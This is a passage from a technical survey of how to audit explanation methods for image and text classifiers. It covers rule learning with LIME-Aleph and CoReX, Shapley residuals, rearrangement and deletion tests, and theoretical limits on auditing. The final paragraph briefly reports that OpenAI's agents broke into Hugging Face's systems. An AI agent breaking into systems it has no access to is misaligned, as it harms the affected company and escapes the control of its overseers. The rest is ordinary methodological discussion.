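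The third step shows the same regions in other positions, so it can test the effect of their arrangement, which masking in place can't. Rabold and colleagues tried LIME-Aleph on small images of coloured squares on a red background. A convolutional network learned whether a green square was to the left of a blue one, with a validation accuracy of 93.5%. For one image, LIME-Aleph kept three regions and generated three positive and four negative examples. Aleph found the rule "a green square is left of a blue square", which classified all seven correctly. For a second image, it found a differently worded rule with the same meaning.

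The second network, which was 98.7% accurate, recognised towers with a blue square at the bottom and a green and a cyan square above it in either order. With three regions, LIME-Aleph produced the rule that the cyan square is on top of another square, which was right on 9 of 11 examples (81.8%). With four regions, it produced the rule that cyan is somewhere above blue. Both rules are true of every tower but also of many images that are not towers, and Rabold and colleagues acknowledge that they are too general.

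Even 100% accuracy is measured only on the few swapped images from which Aleph learned the rule. For example, on red-blue-empty-empty with a threshold of 0.8, swapping the two tiles, or either tile with an empty cell, takes both C and D below the threshold, and swapping the two empty cells changes nothing. LIME-Aleph therefore produces the same examples and the same rule for both, "red is directly left of blue", which is wrong for D. The image empty-red-blue-empty would distinguish them, but it requires shifting both tiles one cell to the right, which no single swap can do.

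### Regions that LIME can miss

LIME-Aleph can find relations only among the regions that LIME keeps, and LIME chooses these by masking, which often works. For example, masking either tile lowers C's output, so both tiles score 0.5 and pass to the next step, even though they matter only in combination.

Selecting regions by their LIME scores, as LIME-Aleph does, fails for a classifier that outputs 1 unless a blue tile is directly left of a red one. On the row red-blue-empty-empty, masking either tile or both leaves the output at 1, so every cell scores 0 and the scores don't distinguish the tiles from the empty cells. But swapping the tiles changes the output to 0, because the tiles matter only through their arrangement. XOR can cause the same problem, since its inputs can also score 0. LIME-Aleph also leaves out regions with negative scores, although a rule might need to include the position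 of one of them.

Rabold and colleagues advise choosing $k$ too large rather than too small. This advice helps if the image has only a few regions. In their experiments, they knew how many squares each image contained. A photograph could have dozens of regions, and 50 regions form 1,225 pairs.

### Rules over parts found inside a network

Later methods replace LIME's regions with parts found using the network's internal features. In *Expressive Explanations of DNNs by Combining Concept Analysis with ILP*, Rabold, Schwalbe and Schmid (2021) trained three networks to distinguish normal faces from faces with the eyes, nose and mouth in the wrong places. They then trained small detectors on each network's internal features to find these parts, recorded which parts were above or to the left of others, and used Aleph to learn a rule for the whole network from 100 images.

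For VGG16, the rule was that an image shows a face if the nose is above the mouth and some other part is above the nose. The rule agreed with the network on 99.6% of 1,998 test images. The figures for the other two networks were 99.05% and 99.75%.

These figures are only weak evidence that the rule describes the network. The networks were more than 99% accurate, so any rule that separates the two kinds of image must agree with them almost always, even if the networks rely on something else. Finding out whether the rule describes the network would require testing both on faces where they might disagree, such as one with the nose and one eye in the right places and the other eye on the chin.

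*Telling More with Concepts and Relations* (Finzel, Hilme and colleagues, 2024) introduced CoReX, which learns rules about the positions of parts without anyone having to name the parts beforehand. It treats each filter in a network's last convolutional layer as a possible part and keeps those whose relevance is above a threshold. The rules agreed with the networks on at least 98.6% of images.

Finzel and colleagues tested whether the networks depended on the parts named in the rules by switching off the irrelevant filters, and then the filters in the rules as well. They measured performance by the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1.

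| Images | Irrelevant filters off | Filters in the rules also off |
|---|---|---|
| Normal and scrambled faces, training set | 0.992 | 0.299 |
| Normal and scrambled faces, test set | 0.992 | 0.669 |
| Teapots and vases, training set | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Healthy and cancerous tissue, test set | 0.937 | 0.937 |

The networks for faces clearly needed those filters. The network for teapots did not, so its rule may describe features that correlate with the decision but aren't necessary for it. Switching off a filter also tests only whether a part matters, because a network that accepted a nose and a mouth in any arrangement would fail in the same way.

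CoReX also provides a real example of a part being lost at the selection stage. Its best rule for teapots required a spout. In one photograph that the network recognised as a teapot, the spout's relevance fell below the threshold, so the rule did not apply and the surrogate rejected the image. The rule's failure doesn't show whether the network made no use of the spout in this photograph or the threshold removed something the network used.

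A rule may also include a relation that does not help distinguish the classes. One CoReX rule for classifying faces as female refers to eyes above a smiling mouth. Eyes are above the mouth in nearly every upright face, so the rule probably distinguishes faces by the smile alone.

### Queries, strange inputs and the choice of relations

Explaining order takes more computation than explaining presence. In the duplicate-symbol experiment, order-sensitive values took about 2,400 evaluations per sequence, compared with 330 for ordinary Shapley values. An exact OrdShap table covers every combination of $2^d$ sets of parts and $d!$ orders, or about 10 million combinations for eight parts. Hill and colleagues therefore sample both sets and orders, and fit the averages and slopes by least squares. LIME-Aleph needs few queries after LIME has finished, but it derives its rule from very few examples.

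Reshuffled sentences are also unlike anything in a classifier's training data. Lu and Datta accept this because they want to explain the model rather than the data, but it can distort the scores. For example, a classifier might depend on a single word and give a neutral output whenever a sentence is out of order. In a 20-word sentence, that word and the 20 order players each get 1/21 of the credit, so about 95% goes to word order. A user might conclude that the classifier analyses grammar, when it only fails on scrambled text. Swapping image regions causes a similar problem because it breaks up edges in a photograph. The regions also fit neatly only if they have the same shape, so Rabold and colleagues used a regular grid.

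Rules avoid some of these difficulties but can use only the relations that someone has supplied. LIME-Aleph had six: left of, right of, above, below, directly on and directly under. Without "directly left of", a rule for C has to use "left of", which also accepts red-empty-blue-empty. The swaps include that image, so the rule's accuracy falls below 100% and the user can see that the rule is imperfect. D depends on particular cells, which none of the six relations can express, but a relation between the tiles fits all the swapped images perfectly, so the user gets no such warning.

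## Audits that compare an explanation with its target model

LIME-Aleph's rule for D fitted every image the method generated, but it gave the wrong answer when both tiles moved one cell to the right. An audit checks for such errors by comparing predictions derived from the explanation with the target's outputs on other inputs. The choice of inputs determines which errors the audit can find.

### Predicting the output on fresh masks

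An auditor can test an attribution with masks by using it as a surrogate that predicts the target model's output on masked inputs. For Shapley values, the prediction is the output on the baseline plus the scores of the parts that remain. The auditor draws new random masks, runs the target on each masked input, and reports how far the predictions are from the actual outputs. A large error means that the parts interact or that the scores are poor estimates.

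An audit must use new masks because a surrogate can overfit the masks it was fitted on. For an image with 50 parts, a linear surrogate has 51 coefficients, including the offset, so it can usually reproduce the outputs on 51 masks exactly, even if those outputs are random. LIME's limit on the number of scored parts reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

The result also depends on how many parts the masks remove. Suppose a classifier outputs 1 if all of its ten parts are present and 0 otherwise. If a mask keeps each part with probability one half, the output is 1 on one mask in 1,024. An explanation that always predicts 0 is therefore right on 99.9% of the masks, although it is wrong about the prediction it was meant to explain. The problem is visible in $R^2$, which is only about 1% even for the best linear surrogate. An auditor should report both accuracy and $R^2$, separately for masks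 that remove one part, a few parts and about half of them.

### Shapley residuals

A single error figure doesn't show which parts interact. *Shapley Residuals* (Kumar, Scheidegger and colleagues, 2021) proposes a way to check whether each part interacts with the others. Every set of parts is a corner of a $d$-dimensional cube. An edge connects two sets that differ by one part, and the number on the edge is the change in output when that part joins. If part $i$ does not interact with any other, the edges where it joins all have the same number.

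Let $\nabla_i v$ list the numbers on all the edges, with the edges of other parts set to 0. Least squares then finds the function $v_i$ on the corners, equal to 0 at the empty set, whose differences along the edges, $\nabla v_i$, come closest to this list. The value of $v_i$ at the full set is the part's Shapley value, and the residual is what the fit leaves over:

$$r_i = \nabla_i v - \nabla v_i.$$

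The residuals of all the parts are zero exactly when $v$ is additive.

Kumar and colleagues compare $x_1 + x_2 + x_3$ with $x_1 + 2x_2x_3$ at (1, 1, 1). If the inputs vary independently around an average of 0, every Shapley value is 1 for both functions. But in the second function, a small increase in $x_2$ changes the output twice as much as the same increase in $x_1$. The residuals are all zero for the first function, but those of $x_2$ and $x_3$ are nonzero for the second. The residual of $x_2$ and $x_3$ as a group is zero, so they interact only with each other.

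With two parts, every entry in a residual is $\Delta/4$ or $-\Delta/4$, where $\Delta$ is the second difference. If we count only the two tiles, the entries are therefore 0 for A and D and $\pm 1/4$ for B and C.

Residuals can also show that a feature with a small score had large effects. Kumar and colleagues trained a decision tree that uses the light level and the hour to predict whether an office is occupied. In one case, including the light level raised the predicted probability by 0.16 if the hour was unknown and lowered it by 0.24 if the hour was known. The Shapley value of light is the average of these two changes, −0.04, which would usually suggest that light hardly mattered.

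A residual can be nonzero even when the target's features don't interact. For example, if the missing features are filled conditionally on the others, the additive function $x_1 + 3x_2$ has nonzero residuals whenever its inputs are correlated. The calculation also needs the output for all $2^d$ sets, which limits it in practice to 20 to 30 parts.

### Removing parts together and separately

Brendel and Bethge test for interactions with far fewer queries. They compare the drop in output when all the parts are masked at once to the sum of the drops when each is masked alone. For $k$ parts, this takes only $k + 2$ queries: the original input, one with each part masked alone, and one with all $k$ parts masked.

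Whether the separate drops sum to more or less than the joint drop indicates how the inputs interact. For AND at (1, 1), the separate drops sum to 2 and the joint drop is 1, because removing either input takes the output from 1 to 0. For OR at the same point, the separate drops are both 0 and the joint drop is again 1, because either input alone keeps the output at 1.

*Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2025) uses OR to criticise sensitivity-n, a common test of attributions that requires the scores of the removed parts to add up to the change in output. When both inputs to OR are 1, removing either one leaves the output unchanged, so each score would have to be 0. But removing both changes the output by 1, so the two scores would also have to sum to 1, which is impossible. An attribution may therefore fail such a test because of an interaction in the target model, not a mistake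 in the scores.

The drops from removing inputs separately can sum to the drop from removing them together even when the inputs interact, because interactions can cancel. Take $x_1x_2 - x_3x_4$ with all four inputs at 1. Removing $x_1$ or $x_2$ lowers the output by 1, removing $x_3$ or $x_4$ raises it by 1, and removing all four leaves it at 0. The separate drops sum to 0 and the joint drop is 0, even though there are two interactions. Testing $x_1$ and $x_2$ as a pair finds one of them, since their separate drops sum to 2 and their joint drop is 1. The auditor should also compare the drops on the logit where possible, because converting it to a probability creates additional interactions.

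### Rearranging the parts

A user who sees a score of 0.5 for the red tile may assume that the tile would contribute 0.5 in any position, although the attribution applies only to the original arrangement. To test this assumption, the auditor keeps all the parts, changes their positions and runs the target model again.

On red-blue-empty-empty, five queries are enough for both this audit and the comparison of joint and separate removals.

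| Classifier | Sum of separate drops | Joint drop | Output after swapping the tiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Removing the tiles separates classifiers A and D from B and C, and swapping the tiles separates A and B from C and D. Identifying all four classifiers therefore takes both audits.

They succeed partly because there are only four candidates. The classifier that accepts touching tiles in either order gives the same five outputs as B.

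An auditor can test all 12 arrangements of the two tiles, but 20 different parts have about $2.4 \times 10^{18}$ arrangements, too many to test. Random sampling can detect common changes. If 1% of arrangements change the output, a random sample of 100 misses all of them 37% of the time, and a sample of 300 misses them 5% of the time. Even if all 300 leave the output unchanged, a rare but important arrangement could still change it. It is therefore better to begin with rearrangements that ought to change the answer, such as noun swaps, and then add random ones.

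Moving patches of an image also creates broken edges, which may change the output by themselves. One control separates the patches with grey strips in both the original and the rearranged image, so that both have visible cuts. The strips can't hide every mismatch between neighbouring patches, so a second control swaps patches that should be interchangeable, such as two pieces of sky. If that swap lowers the score for "bicycle" as much as moving a wheel does, the drop from moving the wheel is not evidence that the classifier depends on the wheel's position.

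A BagNet can serve as a third control if its windows are smaller than the patches. Away from the image border, only windows that cross a seam can change its score, so the drop in its score roughly estimates how much the seams damage local evidence. For text, the equivalent control is a reordering that should not matter, such as changing "a warm, funny film" to "a funny, warm film".

### Comparing the target with an orderless twin

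Another audit checks whether a model known to ignore arrangement would receive the same explanation as the target. If it would, the explanation is not evidence that the target uses arrangement.

For methods based on masking in place, this audit requires no experiment. For any target $f$ and any input whose parts are all different, we can define a twin classifier $h$ that puts whatever parts it receives back into their original places and then runs $f$. The twin is orderless by construction, but its output equals the target's on every masked copy of the input. LIME, Shapley values and pair scores must therefore be the same for both, apart from sampling noise. For red-blue-empty-empty, the twin of C behaves like B and the twin of D behaves like A.

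The construction can fail when parts repeat. Suppose D receives red-red-empty-empty and outputs 0.5. Masking the first red tile lowers the output to 0, while masking the second changes nothing. Both masked images contain one red tile and three empty cells, so an orderless classifier would give them the same output. D's Shapley values are 0.5 for the first tile and 0 for the second, and this difference proves that D depends on arrangement.

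The same check works on text that repeats a word. If a classifier ignores word order, two occurrences of "the" in a sentence must have equal Shapley values. If the values differ by more than any sampling error, the classifier depends on word order. Equal values are inconclusive, because a classifier that depends on word order can also produce them.

For explanations that use gradients or rearranged inputs, the auditor must run the method on both models. Lu and Datta's order-sensitive values pass, since their position scores are 0 for A and B but not for C and D. An exact twin is a better comparison than a separately trained orderless network, whose explanation may differ from the target's simply because it learned different weights for the same words.

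### Deletion and insertion tests

Researchers more often evaluate attributions with a deletion test. They remove the parts in order of their scores, starting with the highest, and record how far the output falls. The usual summary is the average fall over all $N$ steps,

$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[f(x) - f(x^{(i)})\big],$$

where $x^{(i)}$ is the input without its $i$ highest-scoring parts. In text research this is known as comprehensiveness, and a high value is supposed to indicate a faithful ranking. An insertion test starts from the baseline and adds the parts in the same order.

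Such tests misjudge evidence that is redundant, as in OR. The table gives the results at (1, 1) with a baseline of (0, 0).

| Function | Deletion: average fall | Insertion: average output |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| AND | 1 | 0.5 |
| OR | 0.5 | 1 |

The two inputs are interchangeable in each function, so all rankings of them are equally good and get the same result. The deletion score is still twice as high for AND as for OR, because the first deletion from OR has no effect. A review with both "superb" and "wonderful" could behave like OR if either word is enough for a confident positive prediction. OR scores higher on the insertion test, so a low deletion score with a high insertion score suggests redundancy.

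Edin and colleagues give an example with four inputs, all equal to 1. For $0.7(x_1 \text{ OR } x_2) + 0.3(x_3 \text{ OR } x_4)$, the best comprehensiveness any ranking can achieve is 0.6. When AND replaces OR, the best is 0.925 and the worst is 0.65, so even the worst ranking for the AND function scores higher than the best ranking for the OR function.

Their normalised version places each score between the worst and best possible results for that model and input:

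$$\text{NAOPC} = \frac{\text{AOPC} - \text{lowest}}{\text{highest} - \text{lowest}}.$$

Finding the exact limits requires trying all $N!$ orders, which is 3.6 million for ten parts. For longer texts, Edin and colleagues use a beam search, which builds the order step by step and keeps only the most promising partial orders. The search took about ten minutes for a 512-token text with BERT.

On short Yelp reviews, the highest possible score was around 0.3 for one RoBERTa model and 0.8 for one BERT model, so a raw score of 0.25 is close to the best possible for the first and poor for the second. Normalising often changed which models appeared to have the most faithful explanations. On AG-News articles, the rank correlation between raw and normalised comprehensiveness was 0.25 for rankings of models and 0.90 for rankings of attribution methods. For a single model and input, normalising can't change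 the order of the methods, because it rescales all their scores in the same way. Normalising therefore matters most for comparisons between models. Edin and colleagues found eleven published studies that compared models using raw scores.

Even after normalising, a correct attribution can score differently depending on how the inputs interact. The exact Shapley values of the four inputs are 0.35, 0.35, 0.15 and 0.15 for both the OR function and the AND function. Deleting the inputs in that order gives the best possible score for OR, which normalises to 1. For AND it gives 0.85, which normalises to 0.73, because deleting one input from each pair first would have scored better.

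An explanation can also score highly because it was optimised for the test. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) compared LIME with a random search that tries many sets of words and keeps the one with the best test score. With the same computing budget, random search beat LIME in nine of ten comparisons on sufficiency, which measures how well the selected words alone preserve the prediction. The selected words preserve the model's confidence, but the model may have relied on other words when given the whole text.

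### Inputs unlike the training data

Any audit that masks or rearranges inputs faces the objection that an output may change only because the input looks strange. Hase and colleagues reply that, for a single trained model, replacing certain words clearly caused the output to change. A model whose training included such inputs might have responded differently, but it would have been a different model. This reply is sufficient for an audit that only compares predicted and actual outputs on masked inputs.

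However, Hase and colleagues see a different problem with attributing the change in output to training. Suppose a developer trains BERT to classify single words as positive or negative, and an explanation replaces the word with a mask token. The explanation then depends on the model's output for a lone mask token, which never appeared in the training data. That output may be due largely to the random starting weights, but users expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned.

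One remedy is to add a randomly masked copy of every training example, with its original label. On six text data sets, this lowered accuracy on unmasked inputs by an average of 0.7 percentage points and raised accuracy on masked inputs by up to 22.9 points. Most comprehensiveness scores fell. On BoolQ, LIME's score dropped from 52.0 to 36.3, which suggests that the ordinary model's reaction to deletions had depended heavily on how unfamiliar the altered text was.

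Retraining on inputs with parts replaced produces a new classifier, so it doesn't help an auditor examine one already in use. Nor can the method simply be extended to rearrangement, because training on shuffled copies with their original labels would teach the classifier to ignore order, the very property the audit is investigating. An auditor who can't retrain can at least choose the replacement carefully. For BERT on film reviews, replacing words with zeros reduced accuracy by up to 10 points more than replacing them with mask tokens.

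Other audits retrain only for the evaluation. In "remove and retrain", researchers delete the highest-scoring features from every example, train a new network on what is left, and treat a large loss of accuracy as a sign of a good attribution. Many popular methods did no better than random attributions in this test. *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* (Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, 2026) traces much of that result to features with negative scores, which stay in the image and which the new network can use to identify the class.

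Cai and colleagues keep the highest-scoring features and retrain only the last layer, which leaves most of the original network intact. In this test, integrated gradients performed well on a ResNet-50 but hardly better than random on a Swin transformer. Cai and colleagues suspect that opposing effects may have cancelled along the straight path from the baseline, as happens with XOR. The test can still penalise an attribution for giving a redundant feature a low score.

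### Measured effects inside a language model

In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) compared SHAP attributions with the effects of changing features inside the language model GPT-2 Small. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a model's internal values as a long list of features, most of them zero for any given text. They trained a probe to predict the sentiment of film reviews from these features and used SHAP to explain its predictions. Then they changed the features one at a time and measured how much each change shifted GPT-2 towards "wonderful" or "awful" as the next word.

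With a nonlinear probe, score sizes from SHAP and two gradient-based methods had rank correlations of 0.42 to 0.80 with one another. SHAP's correlation with the size of the measured effects was only 0.28, and its correlation with their direction was indistinguishable from zero. Agreement between attribution methods was therefore poor evidence that they had identified what affected GPT-2.

SHAP may not have caused the gap. It explained the probe, which classified about 74% of the validation reviews correctly, but the effects were measured on GPT-2. Even a perfect explanation of the probe would fail this test if the probe relied on features that GPT-2 did not use. Measuring the effects on the probe as well would show whether the mismatch was between SHAP's explanation and the probe or between the probe and GPT-2.

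A second experiment tested whether the scores could identify the features changed by a known edit to a sentence. The measure was the probability that a changed feature ranked above an unchanged one, so guessing would give 0.5. SHAP scored 0.792 when the edit added a clause expressing sentiment, but 0.520 when it deleted the only sentiment word. Xie and Al-Moubayed suspect that a deletion spreads small changes over many features. Low scores on every feature are therefore not evidence that nothing relevant is missing.

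### An auditor who sees only predictions and explanations

People who receive decisions usually can't run any of these tests. A group of job applicants might pool their applications, the company's decisions and its explanations, but they can't test how the company's classifier would treat a masked or rearranged application. In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) studied how many cases such a group would need to check whether the explanations match the classifier.

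In their framework, an explanation at $x$ consists of a region $R_x$ around $x$ and a simple classifier $g_x$ that should agree with the target $f$ inside it. The local loss is the probability that the two disagree on a random case from the region. The auditor chooses a tolerance $\gamma$, such as 0.1, and tries to estimate the share of explanations that exceed it:

$$L_\gamma(E, f) = \Pr_{x}\big[L(E, f, x) \ge \gamma\big],$$

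where $E$ is the explanation method and $L(E, f, x)$ is the local loss at $x$. The auditor receives $n$ random cases, each with its prediction and explanation, and can't choose any of them.

An auditor can check an explanation of one applicant's rejection only against other applicants in the region the explanation covers. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg therefore define locality, $\lambda$, as the smallest probability that a random case falls within an explanation's region. If this probability is one in a million, a thousand applications will almost certainly include no other case from that region, so the auditor would see the same data whether the explanation was accurate or invented.

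Their lower bound makes this precise. Let $\varepsilon$ be the larger of two permitted errors, a relative error in $\gamma$ and an absolute error in the estimated share. For any auditing procedure, there are a classifier and an explanation method with locality $\lambda$ for which the audit fails at least a third of the time if

$$n \le \frac{1}{2592\,\lambda^{1 - 8\varepsilon}}.$$

The theorem requires $\varepsilon < 1/48$, $\gamma < 1/3$, a very small $\lambda$ and a mild condition on the data. It holds even if each explanation just assigns one class to a box-shaped region. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg also describe an audit that succeeds with a number of cases roughly proportional to $1/\lambda$, so auditing is possible when the regions are reasonably large.

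They also show how small the regions can become. In their example, the data lie on three concentric spheres in $d$ dimensions, and the middle sphere belongs to a different class from the other two. At a point on the outer sphere, a linear explanation that covers a ball around the point either errs on at least a sixth of the cases in the ball or covers at most $3^{1-d}$ of the data. The last column of the table gives the lower bound for $\lambda = 3^{1-d}$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$.

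| Features ($d$) | Share of data in the region | Cases needed to expect one in the region | Cases at which an audit can still fail a third of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 1 in 59,049 | 59,049 | 9 |
| 21 | 1 in 3.5 billion | 3.5 billion | 232,000 |
| 31 | 1 in 206 trillion | 206 trillion | 5.7 billion |

The bound is easy to meet for 11 features, but every ten additional features multiply it by about 24,500. It applies to the hardest classifier and to explanations with the given locality, so an audit of the spheres themselves wouldn't necessarily need exactly this many cases. An auditor who knew that the classifier was simple might need far fewer.

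Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg argue that heat maps for images also have extremely small regions, because a linear model fitted around one photograph would hardly work for another. This is plausible, but they did not measure it. The framework does not cover Shapley values because they come with neither a region nor a local classifier. *Learning Conditional Averages* (2026) gives further theoretical support for the negative result on explanations that assign a single class to a region.

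An explanation could pass the audit without being useful. A company could shrink every region to the single case being explained, which would reduce the loss to zero, but the applicant would learn nothing beyond the decision. The auditor may also never see the arrangements that matter, because every case comes from the ordinary data.

### The access that each audit needs

An auditor who can choose inputs is in a much stronger position. In *XAudit*, Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri (2022) study an auditor who wants to know whether a classifier ever responds to a particular feature, and assume the provider answers truthfully. If the classifier is linear and each answer includes the nearest input with the opposite class, one query is enough, because the difference between the queried input and that nearest input is proportional to the classifier's weights. If the feature has the same value in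 both inputs, its weight is zero.

Other explanations may not help an auditor, because a provider can truthfully describe a region in which the prediction stays the same but choose one that reveals nothing beyond the prediction. Without explanations, an auditor can test random pairs of inputs that differ only in the feature of interest. If the predictions differ in at least 1% of all such pairs, testing about 300 will find a difference with 95% probability, by the same calculation as for random rearrangements.

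| Audit | Access needed |
|---|---|
| Prediction on fresh masks | Scores for masked inputs of the auditor's choice, plus the attribution and its baseline |
| Shapley residuals | Scores for all $2^d$ masked inputs |
| Joint and separate removal | Scores for masked inputs |
| Rearrangement | Scores for rearranged inputs, or class labels if the new arrangement should change the class |
| Comparison with an orderless twin | None for masking methods; otherwise the explanation program and a way to run it on both models |
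| Deletion and insertion | Scores for masked inputs and a ranking of the parts |
| Tests with retraining | The training data and permission to train a copy |
| Effects of internal features | The network's weights, or a way to change its internal values |

An audit based only on labels can mislead. Suppose the provider accepts an image if its score is at least 0.75 and reports only this decision. A and B then give the same answer on every image, because both accept only images that contain both tiles. C and D give the same answers on all five audit images. Comparing joint and separate removal would suggest an interaction in all four classifiers, although two of them compute additive scores.

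All these tests also assume that the answers come from the classifier in use. Masked and rearranged inputs are easy to recognise, so a dishonest provider could answer them differently. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained networks to detect when a developer had returned a classifier's response to a different input. Access to the classifier's hidden layers was decisive for this task, whereas more data and computing power helped more when estimating how differently a classifier treats two groups. The classifiers in both experiments were small, so the amounts of access and data may not apply to large models.

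Outside investigators sometimes lack even basic access to a model. Goyal and colleagues describe the external investigation after OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three researchers had six days at OpenAI's offices and could not query the main model involved. An auditor under those terms could not test how that model responds to masked or rearranged inputs.
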